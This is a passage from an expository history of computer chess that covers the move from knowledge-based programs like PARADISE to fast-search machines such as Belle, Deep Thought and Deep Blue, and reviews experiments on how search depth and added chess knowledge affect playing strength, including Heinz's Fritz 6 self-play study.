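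David Wilkins's PARADISE, a working program from around 1980, had about 200 rules for recognising patterns. These patterns suggested plans, and the program used search mainly to check whether a plan worked. Wilkins tested it on sharp positions from master games in which one side had a winning combination. It found combinations as deep as 19 ply by examining only tens or hundreds of positions. With a branching factor of 6, a uniform search to that depth would have needed to examine about 600 trillion. This was evidence that knowledge can replace a huge amount of search, at least where there is a combination to find. But PARADISE was far too slow for tournament play, and Wilkins hadn't designed it for quiet positions.

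PIONEER and PARADISE never played a championship game against a full-width program. The tournament record is therefore evidence against the idea that anyone could have finished a program like these in the 1970s or early 1980s and made it fast enough to compete, but it is much weaker evidence about how well one would have played.

### Machines built for speed

Belle, by contrast, was conceptually simple. Thompson and Condon (1988), in *Belle Chess Hardware*, attribute its advantage over other programs to speed. As ordinary software, it searched about 200 positions per second. Special circuits to generate moves, evaluate positions and store results raised that to 160,000. By the arithmetic of the previous section, this 800-fold gain is worth about 3.7 ply.

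Belle tied with Chaos for first place at the 1980 world championship and won the playoff convincingly. Chaos was one of the few selective programs still competing, and Marsland called the playoff perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. That seems too strong, since Chaos had scored just as many points in the tournament itself without any special hardware. Belle's rating is better evidence because it rests on many more games. In 1983 Belle became the first machine to reach 2200, the level of an American master.

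That same year Belle lost the world title to Cray Blitz. Belle's other main successor was HiTech, which Berliner built with Carl Ebeling. Berliner had turned to special hardware after two programs based on chess knowledge. HiTech generated moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board, but it also had a fairly elaborate evaluation function. Berliner later tested HiTech against a version with less knowledge. HiTech won the North American championship in 1985 and in 1988 became the first computer to earn the title of Senior Master, which requires a rating of 2400.

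Neither of these machines was as fast as Belle. Hsu and colleagues give 100,000 positions per second for Cray Blitz and 120,000 for HiTech. The leading programs of the mid-1980s therefore overtook Belle without searching faster, so some of their advantage must have come from evaluation or from better use of the search.

The 1986 world championship ended in a four-way tie, which Cray Blitz won on tiebreak after HiTech misplayed a better position against it. Marsland notes that Rebel, a little-known program running on a microprocessor, would have won the event if it had used its advantages in its last game. Histories of computer chess might then have given a different account of the importance of supercomputers.

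### Deep Thought

Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, used Belle's design as the basis for a single chip that generated moves ten times as fast as HiTech's 64 chips. He and three fellow students built a machine called ChipTest around it, using parts worth at most about $1,000. ChipTest had serious bugs in its first tournament, in 1986, and scored 50 percent. A year later it was searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, and it won every game at the North American championship, including one against Cray Blitz.

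The change came from selective search as well as speed. Hsu had noticed that programs sometimes entered long sequences of forced moves without either having calculated how they would end, so the winner was lucky. His remedy, the singular extension, searched a line more deeply whenever one reply in a position was much better than all the others. When a player is slowly losing a trapped bishop, for example, the good replies run out one by one, so these lines get the extra depth. Hsu and colleagues wrote that ChipTest's victory ended "the reign of pure brute force", and that almost all top programs by 1990 had some selective search. Unlike the old Type B programs, these newer programs could search some moves further without having to discard the rest.

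The students' next machine, Deep Thought, reached 750,000 positions per second. They also let the computer set most of the weights in its evaluation function, which had about 120 parameters. They took 900 master games and assumed that the position after a master's move was usually better than the positions after the moves he rejected. A program then calculated the weights that best fitted these preferences. The team judged the resulting function to be about as good as the hand-tuned ones in HiTech and Cray Blitz, but still worse than those of the top commercial chess computers.

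In November 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first place in a strong tournament in California. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 percent in 10 tournament games against grandmasters and 86 percent in 14 against international masters, and had a rating of 2552. It also won all four games of a match against David Levy, who had bet against the programs of the 1970s.

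In October 1989 Kasparov easily won two games against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought, which could search more than two million positions per second. The new software had defects, so the team went back to two processors for a game against the former champion Anatoly Karpov. Deep Thought reached a drawn position and then blundered. The team thought a working six-processor version would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake, so the lack of speed was due to unfixed software defects. Deep Thought also lost a game in 1989 to Mephisto, a commercial microcomputer program, six months after winning the world computer championship.

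### Deep Blue

IBM hired Hsu and two of his colleagues, and its Deep Blue project grew out of Deep Thought. In 1990 the team expected that speed alone would make the next machine a serious challenger to the world champion, and that other improvements would then let it win.

The version of Deep Blue that played in 1997 was an IBM computer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, according to its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001). One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others. The others searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies, followed captures until the position was quiet, and evaluated the result.

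Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so together they could in theory search about a billion. Coordinating the chips wasted much of this capacity. Deep Blue typically searched about 100 million positions per second in sharp positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones, and averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the match. At that average it examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, less than half the low end of Marsland and Björnsson's estimate of 50 to 100 billion.

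In three minutes the program searched every line to about 12 ply on average, and forcing lines much further. It gave each side credit for moves in a line that were forced or that created serious threats. When a side had enough credit, the program used it to search the line more deeply. This prevented a single forcing move from triggering a large extra search, but let the program follow a real attack much deeper.

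Deep Blue's evaluation function had more than 8,000 features, including pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and rooks on open files. People chose most of the features and set most of the weights by hand. The chips computed the features in dedicated circuits, so extra knowledge took up space on the chip but added little computing time. Deep Blue's designers therefore largely avoided the trade-off between speed and knowledge that other programmers faced.

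The grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three other strong players built Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, choosing lines that suited the machine. Beyond the book, Deep Blue could use statistics from 700,000 games, and it could look up the correct result for endings with five or fewer pieces.

An earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The machine won the first game, but Kasparov won three of the next five and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2. The builders decided afterwards that the search was good enough. They more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, adding to its roughly 6,400 features. Many of the additions dealt with weaknesses that had appeared against Kasparov or in practice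 games with Benjamin.

In May 1997 the new machine beat Kasparov in New York by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that speed, "though secondary, remained important" in the preparations. The team's position had changed considerably since 1990. Campbell and colleagues call the search capacity, the extensions and the evaluation function all critical.

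The 1997 match showed that a machine could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but it measured the machine's strength very imprecisely. A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 59 rating points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 160 points weaker than Kasparov to 350 points stronger. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. A player 100 points weaker still wins about 9 percent of such matches.

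Even these figures depend on treating the six games as repeated trials of one fixed machine, but the team changed the evaluation weights between games. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw. In the sixth, he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice in the opening and lost in 19 moves. Deep Blue played the sacrifice from its opening book, so the decisive move of the match came from human preparation. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, so no better measurement was possible.

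### Speed and rating side by side

From one leading program to the next, speed and strength increased together. The search depths for the middle three machines in this table are calculations that assume three minutes per move and a branching factor of 6.

| Program | Positions per second | Depth in ply | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack VI, 1967 | 10 | 5, selective | 1523 |
| Belle, 1983 | 160,000 | 9.6 | 2200 |
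| HiTech, 1988 | 120,000 | 9.4 | 2400 |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 750,000 | 10.4 | 2552 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | 12.2, plus extensions | beat a champion rated about 2800 |

From Mac Hack to Deep Blue, speed doubled between 23 and 24 times while strength rose by roughly 1,300 points, or about 55 points per doubling. That figure also includes gains from better search methods and evaluation functions. Over the same thirty years, programmers adopted iterative deepening, large tables of stored positions and singular extensions, and evaluation functions grew from Greenblatt's fifty rules to thousands of features. HiTech was slower than Belle but about 200 points stronger in the table, which shows how much such improvements could matter.

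The effect of money is also hard to separate from the other factors, though the link is less consistent. IBM paid for Deep Blue's chips, the years of work on its evaluation, and the grandmasters' help. ChipTest, however, cost less than many used cars and beat a program running on a supercomputer. This was possible because Hsu could design chips and had free access to a government-funded service that made them.

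The programs were also not independent of one another. Levy, who attended the tournaments for years as a commentator, told Schaeffer's readers that programmers swapped ideas between rounds and went home knowing how everyone else did things. He thought this was the main reason programs kept improving. Deep Thought's chip descended from Belle's, and HiTech later adopted singular extensions from Deep Thought. Murray Campbell worked on both HiTech and Deep Thought. Thompson (1990) introduced a book that described Deep Thought, HiTech and Cray Blitz in detail. He wrote that the book contained no real secrets and that all three programs were "intensive applications of technology and known techniques".

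## Experiments on search depth and playing strength

Around 1980, computer-chess programmers began testing the value of search depth by changing only a program's depth or speed and measuring how much its playing strength changed. They all found that an extra ply made a program much stronger, but they disagreed about whether each ply added less than the one before. Nobody played enough games to answer that until 2000.

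### The technology curve and Newborn's rule

*The technology chess program* (1972) describes TECH, a very simple program written by James Gillogly of Carnegie Mellon University. TECH searched every move, counted only material at the end of each line, and used a little positional analysis to choose between moves that led to equal material. Gillogly proposed it as a benchmark that would improve as computers improved. If a program with more chess knowledge couldn't beat TECH on the same machine, that knowledge was of little use.

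Gillogly introduced the "technology curve" in his 1978 dissertation. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it plots playing strength against the binary logarithm of positions searched per second, so each step to the right is a doubling of speed. Every doubling adds the same number of rating points if the curve is a straight line, and fewer than the one before if it bends downward.

TECH itself was a weak player, and it gained a great deal from extra time. In *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, a message to a chess newsgroup, Gillogly (1981) recalled that raising its allowance for 50 moves from 120 minutes to 150 added about 80 points, and that going to 180 minutes added another 80. The whole increase is only 0.58 of a doubling, so this works out at roughly 270 points per doubling. He expected the gains to start levelling off a few rating classes higher. (He also estimated that TECH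 could never search beyond about 13 ply. That would take some 400,000 processors, and with more of them the speed of light would become an obstacle.)

Newborn approached the question differently, also in 1978. He took existing programs and plotted the number of positions each one searched in three minutes against its results in tournaments. From this he suggested a rule: doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. To convert the rule into plies, one needs the branching factor b:

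points per ply = points per doubling × log₂ b

Thompson and Condon assumed a branching factor of 5.5 for Belle. Since log₂ 5.5 is 2.46, each additional ply requires 2.46 doublings and should add about 246 points, which they rounded to 250.

Newborn based his rule on tournament results between programs that differed in more than speed. The rule could therefore describe those programs accurately and still be wrong about how well one of them would play on a faster computer.

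### Belle against itself

Thompson avoided this problem by making Belle play itself. In his first experiment, published in 1982, one copy of Belle searched one ply deeper than the other but was otherwise identical. He played five matches of 20 games, from 4 ply against 3 up to 8 against 7. The four-ply version beat the three-ply version 16–4, and the five-ply version beat the four-ply version 14½–5½.

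Running the rating formula backward turns a score E into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E))

A score of 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, gives a difference of 241 rating points, and 14½ out of 20 gives 168. The average over all five matches was 246 points per ply, almost exactly what Newborn's rule predicted, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking.

In 1983 Thompson and Condon published a larger experiment, in which versions of Belle searching from 4 to 9 ply all played one another. Ratings rose by an average of 217 points per ply, though they seemed to rise a little more slowly from about 6 ply onward. Thompson and Condon noted that the ratings were not growing as fast as the rule predicted, and left any major conclusions to the reader.

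Other programmers ran similar experiments over the next 14 years, and *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the results. Some experiments varied search depth and others varied time or speed. The last column of this table puts all the results on one scale by assuming Thompson and Condon's branching factor of 5.5, though the true figure must have differed between programs.

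| Year | Program | What varied | Games per match | Average gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 ply | 20 | 246 per ply | 100 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 ply | 20 | 217 per ply | 88 |
| 1988 | TechMate | time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | HiTech | 4 to 9 ply | 16 | 195 per ply | 79 |
| 1990 | LoTech, a reduced HiTech | 4 to 9 ply | 16 | 232 per ply | 94 |
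| 1994 | Zugzwang | speed | 50 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3 to 9 ply | 20 | 228 per ply | 93 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 ply | 80 | about 200 per ply | 81 |

Seven of the eight results lie between 79 and 109 points per doubling, which is quite close agreement for programs by different people on very different hardware. The exception, TechMate, ran on Atari ST home computers and gained more, and TECH gained more still. This may mean that weak, slow programs gain more from a doubling than strong ones, although Gillogly was quoting TECH's ratings from memory, and each of the other figures comes from matches between copies of one program.

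### Was the curve bending?

The shape of the curve mattered to both sides of the dispute. If every ply added 200 points, programmers could wait for faster computers to search deeper and play better. If the gains were shrinking, speed would help less and less, and chess knowledge would become relatively more valuable.

The published experiments gave conflicting results. Szabo and Szabo (1988), the programmers of TechMate, combined 6,882 games of their own with the Belle results and concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines and algorithms become more powerful. Peter Mysliwietz doubled the speed of Zugzwang nine times and saw no decline in the advantage. With The Turk, the deeper version's winning margin grew from 6 ply onward.

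Most people nevertheless expected the gains to shrink eventually, since no program can improve on perfect play. Extra depth already brought smaller and smaller gains in Othello and checkers. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that the same was true of chess, but that the many errors chess programs made at depths up to 9 ply hid the effect. According to Heinz, they also blamed the unusual length of games between copies of one program for hiding it.

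A simple model shows how frequent errors could have this effect. In the model, serious errors happen at random, the program that makes more of them loses, and an extra ply removes a third of them. If the shallower version averages six errors a game and the deeper one four, the deeper one scores about 73 percent and only one game in ten is a draw. If both play ten times more accurately, averaging 0.6 and 0.4 errors, the extra ply still removes a third of the errors, but the deeper version scores only 57 percent because 46 percent of the games are drawn. When errors are common, even a modest improvement in each move has many chances to affect the result.

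Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) took the same view in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*. They called the earlier findings of a linear increase misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs. Heinz agreed that diminishing returns probably existed, but he doubted that this evidence, or the evidence from any self-play experiment in the table, would survive rigorous statistical testing.

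### Twenty games are too few

In February 1999 Henri Arsenault suggested on a chess newsgroup that someone play the commercial program Fritz against itself at different search depths (Arsenault, 1999, *Suggested chess experiment*). He guessed that 9 games per match would give 90 percent confidence and 16 games 95 percent. Ernst Heinz, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, replied that it would take 500 to 1,000 games.

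The reason is in the standard error. If a program scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that score is

s = √(w(1 − w)/n)

and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Take a program that scores 15 points out of 20, which was typical of these experiments. Here w is 0.75 and s is 0.097, so the interval runs from 56 to 94 percent. In rating terms, the extra ply could be worth anything from about 40 points to about 480. The result is good evidence that the deeper version is stronger, but it gives very little idea of how much stronger.

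This calculation is a bit too pessimistic, because it counts each pair of draws as a win and a loss. Guy Haworth's *Self-Play* corrected this in 2003 by giving the variance per game as w(1 − w) − d/4, where d is the fraction of drawn games. If our program got its 15 points from 12 wins, 6 draws and 2 losses, the interval narrows to between 60 and 90 percent, or about 70 to 380 rating points, which is still far too wide to show a curve bending.

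Averages over several matches are more reliable. Thompson's figure of 246 points per ply, from five matches, has a margin of error of about 85 points either way, so he had established that an extra ply was worth a lot. But to tell whether the gains were shrinking, he had to compare individual matches, and the difference between two of them has a margin of about 270 points. If the gain had halved from 250 points to 125 between 4 ply and 8, he would probably have missed it.

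HiTech's results illustrate the problem. In the newsgroup discussion, the programmer Robert Hyatt reproduced the full table of scores. From 5 ply against 4 up to 9 against 8, the deeper version scored 13½, 12, 12, 13 and 13 points out of 16. The first two scores could be read as a decline and the last four as a rise, but a single game going the other way would change either pattern.

Heinz calculated that it takes about 500 games to measure a difference of 70 points with 95 percent confidence, and about 1,000 games to measure a difference of 40 to 50 points. Even Mysliwietz's results, among the better ones, were consistent with any difference from 76 to 143 points. None of the experiments could confirm diminishing returns or rule them out.

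### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz then did the experiment properly. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the time, so that others could buy a copy and repeat his work. Its publisher had added a handicap-match option at his request. He ran the experiment on ordinary PCs for several months, starting in December 1999.

To keep the games fair and varied, Heinz drew the openings at random from a large opening book and used each one for two games, with the colours reversed. Otherwise, two copies of a program can easily play the same game twice, and a repeated game adds no information. He also turned off the program's learning from earlier games and gave both copies the same amount of memory. As a check, he played 2,500 games between two identical 8-ply copies. White scored 51.4 percent, so neither side had much of an advantage.

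The main experiment had seven matches totaling 14,650 games. Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth published the completed results. The percentages here are from the original series, and the last two columns compare the rating gains in the original and extended series.

| Depth in ply | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Gain, 14,650 games | Gain, 21,000 games |
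|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 84 |

The gain halved, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth. Heinz's intervals show with 95 percent confidence that each of the last four gains was smaller than either of the first two. They don't establish the exact shape of the decline. He could not rule out that the gain was constant from 5 to 8 ply and constant at a lower level from 8 to 12, but he thought this very unlikely because the scores kept falling.

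Haworth found that Heinz had been too cautious, partly because of how he treated draws. With the completed data, Haworth was more than 99.9 percent confident that the deeper version's score fell from 6 to 8 to 10 to 12 ply, and also from 7 to 9 to 11. Some single steps are less certain. The initial rise from 159 to 169 points may be chance, or an extra ply may become more useful at first, when both versions search so little that they often blunder.

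An increase in draws explains more than half of the decline. The deeper version lost about one game in nine throughout, but it gradually won fewer games and drew more. It won 81 percent of decisive games at 6 ply against 5, and still won 75 percent at 12 against 11. If draws had stayed at 30.5 percent, the last gain would have been about 126 points instead of 84. Draws should become more common if both versions make fewer losing mistakes, as in the model above, so Heinz's results fit Junghanns and colleagues' explanation fairly well. The results also show that the decline began before 9 ply, in a range where earlier experiments had been inconclusive.

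The experiment used only Fritz 6, so Heinz wanted other programs tested in case the results were peculiar to it. Haworth also asked whether the results were specific to Fritz 6, why the rate of losses had no trend, and whether the deeper version's score would eventually fall to 50 percent or settle above it.

### What counts as one ply

In "fixed-depth" experiments, as Heinz pointed out, the experimenter usually limits only the nominal depth. A program searching to 8 ply still extends some lines and cuts others short, as it would in a normal game, although in the theoretical sense of the term it would follow every line for exactly 8 ply. An 8-ply search by Belle and one by Fritz 6 therefore involved quite different amounts of work.

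Over time, programs also needed less extra computation to search one ply deeper. Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* describes later self-play experiments by Ed Schröder with his program ProDeo, which he thought had a branching factor of only about 2. At that rate, an extra ply takes one doubling of search time, compared with about 2.5 doublings in Belle. If ProDeo gained 100 points per ply, its gain per doubling would match Belle's at 246 points per ply. Comparing only the gains per ply would therefore greatly understate how useful faster computers remained.

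The same wiki page quotes a different objection, that searching 12 ply against 11 is a smaller relative advantage than searching 6 against 5. On this view, a fair test would compare 6 against 5 with 12 against 10. In the completed Fritz series, the last two gains add up to an advantage of about 176 points for 12 ply over 10, compared with 159 for 6 over 5, so by that standard returns did not diminish.

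For the dispute about speed, Heinz's one-ply steps are the better test, because each extra ply multiplies the work by about the same factor at 12 ply as at 6. A given speed-up therefore adds about the same number of plies at either depth, and Heinz's results show that its benefit shrinks as depth increases. The objection is still right that whether a curve looks straight or bent depends on the scale of the horizontal axis.

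### Changes of move at greater depth

Self-play becomes very slow at high depths, so in 1985 Newborn suggested counting how often a program changes its preferred move when it searches a ply deeper, since the new move is presumably better. This can be done on a set of test positions without playing any games. Newborn did this with Belle for 447 positions, searching to 11 ply, and the results agreed closely with Thompson's matches.

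In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions, this time to 14 ply. From 9 ply to 14, Crafty still switched to a new best move about 15 to 17 percent of the time with each additional ply. Heinz got similar results with his own program, DarkThought, which still switched about 15 percent of the time at 16 ply.

Crafty's rate of changes measures how often the move changes, not how much each change improves play, so a steady rate doesn't rule out diminishing returns. A program that switches between two equally good moves gains nothing. Heinz's Fritz matches showed the gains shrinking between 9 and 12 ply, where Crafty's rate held steady, so the rate seems to be a poor guide to playing strength at those depths.

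Guid and Bratko later studied what influences these results, using more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that diminishing returns from deeper search depended on the value of the positions and on the quality of the program's evaluation function. This complicates the original dispute, because the benefit of searching another ply depends partly on how much chess knowledge the program already contains.

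Later programs have gained even less from extra speed, though some researchers have not followed Heinz's advice about sample sizes. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a 100-game test in which the modern program Stockfish gained only 14 points from having twice as much time as its opponent. Even if four-fifths of the games were draws, the 95 percent interval would run from 16 points weaker to 44 points stronger.

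### Self-play and human opponents

A program that gains 200 points against a copy of itself by searching deeper may gain fewer against people. The two copies share an evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions in the same way. Neither can exploit the other's strategic weaknesses, and search depth, their only difference, largely decides the games. The deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent does and a little more. A human opponent can head for positions that the program evaluates badly, where an extra ply helps much less.

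HiTech's developers had already raised this doubt in 1990, and Heinz treated it as unresolved. He still thought self-play was the best method available, because it isolates the effect of search. Nobody could play thousands of tournament games against grandmasters with each version of a program.

The tournament record offers a rough check on Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling of search speed. Speed doubled 9.6 times between Belle in 1983 and Deep Blue in 1997, so by that rule Deep Blue should have been about 960 points stronger than Belle. Its narrow win over Kasparov suggests a gain nearer 600 points, or 62 per doubling, and part of that came from better evaluation and search extensions.

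Speed therefore seems to have added much less playing strength against people than self-play had suggested. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from self-play exaggerating the gains and how much from the gains shrinking at greater depth. Six games are also too few to measure Deep Blue's strength well.

### Smaller gains are still gains

Deeper search kept making Fritz 6 stronger, though with diminishing returns. The twelfth ply added half as much as the seventh, but its 84 rating points still correspond to a score of 62 percent against the 11-ply version. Together, the seven gains put the 12-ply version about 890 points above the 5-ply one.

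Perfect play must set a ceiling somewhere, but a few measurements between 5 and 12 ply also can't show how far away it is. From the seventh ply to the twelfth, each gain was on average about 87 percent of the one before. If that pattern continued forever, all further plies together would add about 560 points, and Fritz would approach a ceiling. If each gain were instead proportional to one divided by the depth, the gains would also have shrunk, from 169 points at 7 ply to about 99 at 12, but the total would keep growing without limit.

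Shrinking gains from deeper search changed the trade-off between speed and knowledge. If an addition to the evaluation function halves a program's speed, it has to add at least as much strength as doubling the speed would. That was about 100 points for Belle in 1982. For Fritz 6 at 12 ply, it was about 34 points with a branching factor of 5.5, or 53 with a branching factor of 3. As programs searched deeper, knowledge that had once slowed them too much to be worth adding could begin to make them stronger.

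## Experiments on added chess knowledge

A programmer deciding whether a piece of chess knowledge is worth the computing time it takes needs to know how much strength it adds. The obvious experiment reverses Thompson's by having two copies of a program search to the same depth, with the knowledge in only one of them. Few people ran this experiment. Knowledge is harder to test than depth, which is a single number, because it consists of dozens or hundreds of rules, and the value of any one rule turned out to depend on which others the program already had.

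### Taking Phoenix apart

Schaeffer (1984) asked how useful the knowledge in chess programs is, which kinds matter, and whether a program can have too much. Schaeffer and Marsland (1985), in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*, reported two experiments on these questions with their program Phoenix. They divided its knowledge into eight routines and kept the tactics routine in every version. The other seven were space and mobility, centre control, king safety, pawn weaknesses, pawn structure, a planner, and a set of "incremental scores".

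In one experiment they started with a version of Phoenix that had only tactics and played it against seven others, each with one extra routine. They kept the routine that helped most, tried the remaining six on top of it, and repeated this until the program was complete. In the other experiment they started with the complete program and removed routines. Each experiment needed 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 matches of 20 games, and every version searched 5 ply. The experiments took more than six months of computing.

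Schaeffer and Marsland wanted to test only middlegame knowledge, so each game started ten moves in and stopped when it reached an endgame. Cray Blitz then scored the final position between 0 and 1, counting an advantage of a full pawn as a win. This saved time, but it made the results depend on another program's evaluation function.

The tactics-only version had a rating of about 1110, and the results implied a rating of 1786 for the complete program, close to its tournament rating of 1840. Almost half of the 676-point improvement came from the space and mobility routine, which was the simplest to write and needed no real expertise. Shannon's bonus of 0.1 for each legal move is a similar rule. The three largest routines, which held the most rules, added the least to the rating.

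Schaeffer and Marsland saw a law of diminishing returns in these shrinking gains, but part of the decline follows from their method. If an experimenter always adds the most useful remaining routine, the gains will tend to shrink even when the routines are independent of one another. The better evidence for diminishing returns is that the largest routines were added last, even though the people who wrote them presumably expected them to be worth the effort.

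The pawn-structure routine seems to have done harm. A version with tactics, mobility and centre control played worse with the routine added, losing to the original version by 8.85 to 11.15, a difference of about 40 rating points. This result alone is weak evidence, because a single 20-game match has a margin of error of up to 160 points. But removing the routine in the other experiment also often improved the program's play. The experimenters suggested that the routine might contain a bug, express its ideas badly, or build on elementary concepts that Phoenix lacked.

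The two experiments also ranked the routines differently. Mobility was the most valuable routine to add to a program that knew only tactics, but pawn weaknesses was the most valuable to keep in the complete program. Adding the planner brought almost no benefit, and its value became clear only when it was removed. A rule therefore has no fixed value in rating points, and a programmer who tests one rule at a time may discard one that would have helped later.

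Every version searched 5 ply however long that took, so the slower versions were not penalized for the time their extra knowledge took. The slowdown that would have cancelled the gain can be estimated. Schaeffer and Marsland put an extra ply at about 250 points, so the 676 points from Phoenix's knowledge were equivalent to 2.7 ply. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching that much deeper takes about 100 times as long, so the knowledge would have been worth including up to a slowdown of about 100 times. The six routines other than mobility together added roughly 350 points, or 1.4 ply, which a slowdown of about 11 times would have cancelled.

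### HiTech against LoTech

In 1990 Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling published an experiment that varied both chess knowledge and search depth. They made LoTech, a version of HiTech with less chess knowledge, and ran both programs at every depth from 4 to 9 ply. Each of the 12 resulting contestants played a 16-game match against every other, for 66 matches and 1,056 games in all.

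Unlike Thompson's and Schaeffer's matches, the design could test whether knowledge matters more or less as search gets deeper. Heinz's survey of such experiments gives each version's average rating gain per ply, but not their scores against each other at equal depth. Between 4 and 9 ply, HiTech gained 5 × 195 = 975 points and LoTech gained 5 × 232 = 1,160. If both averages come from one rating list, HiTech's lead was 185 points smaller at 9 ply than at 4.

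Deeper search by both programs should narrow the gap between them if it finds some of what HiTech's added knowledge was meant to predict. LoTech could also make up a deficit by searching further than HiTech. One more ply was worth about 232 rating points to LoTech and took about five and a half times as long to search, so that much extra time would erase any smaller lead HiTech had at equal depth.

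But 16 games establish very little about any single pairing. One side has to score at least 12 points out of 16 to be judged stronger with 95 percent confidence, and a version with a true lead of 100 rating points would do that only about a quarter of the time. The tournament as a whole is more informative, since each version played 176 games. Many of those were mismatches, however, and the deeper version's routine wins in them are little help in measuring its exact strength. A change of 185 rating points is near the limit of what this tournament could detect, and Heinz judged that its results were not statistically significant. They are only weak evidence that knowledge is worth less at greater depth.

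### HiTech gets stronger without getting faster

HiTech's rating against human players rose even though the machine got no faster. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) gives its rating as 2233 in October 1985, 2301 that December, 2359 in July 1986 and an estimated 2405 in July 1988. By Newborn's rule, gaining those 172 points from speed alone would have required a machine more than three times as fast.

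Added knowledge does not explain all of HiTech's 172-point improvement. The team spent about a year rebuilding the hardware that recognised patterns on the board, but they also improved the search, and Campbell added singular extensions. HiTech's opponents changed too. Berliner thought that much of its early rise came from people who played carelessly and threw away winning positions. By 1988 about a third of players refused to face a computer, and most of the rest came prepared, some having studied every HiTech game they could find. The early ratings may therefore have been too high, in which case the real improvement was larger than the ratings showed.

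From August 1987, when the new recognisers were working, HiTech played 48 rated games in the United States:

| Opponents | HiTech's score |
|---|---|
| Below 2200 | 15–0 |
| 2200 to 2399 | 14½–6½ |
| 2400 to 2499 | 3–1 |
| Top 50 in the country | 1–7 |

HiTech's performance rating over these games was 2440, with a margin of error of roughly 100 points. Although Berliner championed chess knowledge, he thought that a machine would probably remain inferior to any class of players who could search deeper than it could, and that players above 2500 could still search deeper than HiTech. The last row of the table fits this view.

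He also noted that Cray Blitz, which had taken over winning the computer tournaments in 1983, never did much on the human rating scale. He blamed its rather poor knowledge. Berliner was hardly a neutral judge of a rival program, but if he was right, matches between programs understate the value of knowledge, for the same reason that self-play may exaggerate the value of depth. (This is also awkward for the Phoenix experiments, in which Cray Blitz was the referee.)

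### The trade-off curve and the noisy oracle

By the mid-1990s researchers had estimated the value of an extra ply of search and, less often, of added knowledge, and Junghanns and Schaeffer tried to relate the two. They began by noting that a program with perfect knowledge needs no search, as in Nim, and that one with exhaustive search needs no knowledge. Neither is possible in an interesting game, so every real program lies somewhere between.

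A graph can show this trade-off, with search on one axis and knowledge on the other. A curve joins all the combinations that play equally well, so a program can give up some knowledge and stay on the curve by searching more. The slope at any point is the rate at which search and knowledge substitute for each other.

The Fritz 6 results allow a rough calculation of that rate. Take a piece of knowledge that adds 100 rating points at equal depth:

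1. The seventh ply was worth 169 points to Fritz, so near that depth the knowledge replaces 100/169, or 0.59 of a ply.
2. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching 0.59 of a ply deeper takes 2.7 times as long. The knowledge is worth adding if it slows the program by less than that.
3. The twelfth ply was worth only 84 points, so near that depth the same knowledge replaces 1.19 ply and can slow the program by as much as 7.6 times.

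However, the calculation assumes that the knowledge still adds 100 points at 12 ply, which the LoTech result gives some reason to doubt. If it added only 50 points, the break-even slowdown at 12 ply would again be 2.7. The break-even slowdown rises with depth only if the value of knowledge falls more slowly than the value of a ply. HiTech against LoTech was the experiment best suited to testing whether it does, but it was too small to settle the question.

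Junghanns and Schaeffer also needed a way to measure knowledge. When someone adds rules to a program, as with Phoenix, the result depends on how well they wrote the rules. Junghanns and Schaeffer introduced a new measure, the "noisy oracle", and applied it to chess, Othello and checkers. An oracle is a source that supplies the right answer, and noise makes it wrong some of the time. By setting the amount of noise, an experimenter can vary the quality of the knowledge, much like search depth.

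A made-up example shows how an oracle can express a ply of search as an amount of knowledge. Suppose a program finds the best move in 60 percent of positions at one depth and 70 percent at the next. To match the deeper version, the shallower one could take a perfect oracle's advice in a fraction f of positions, where

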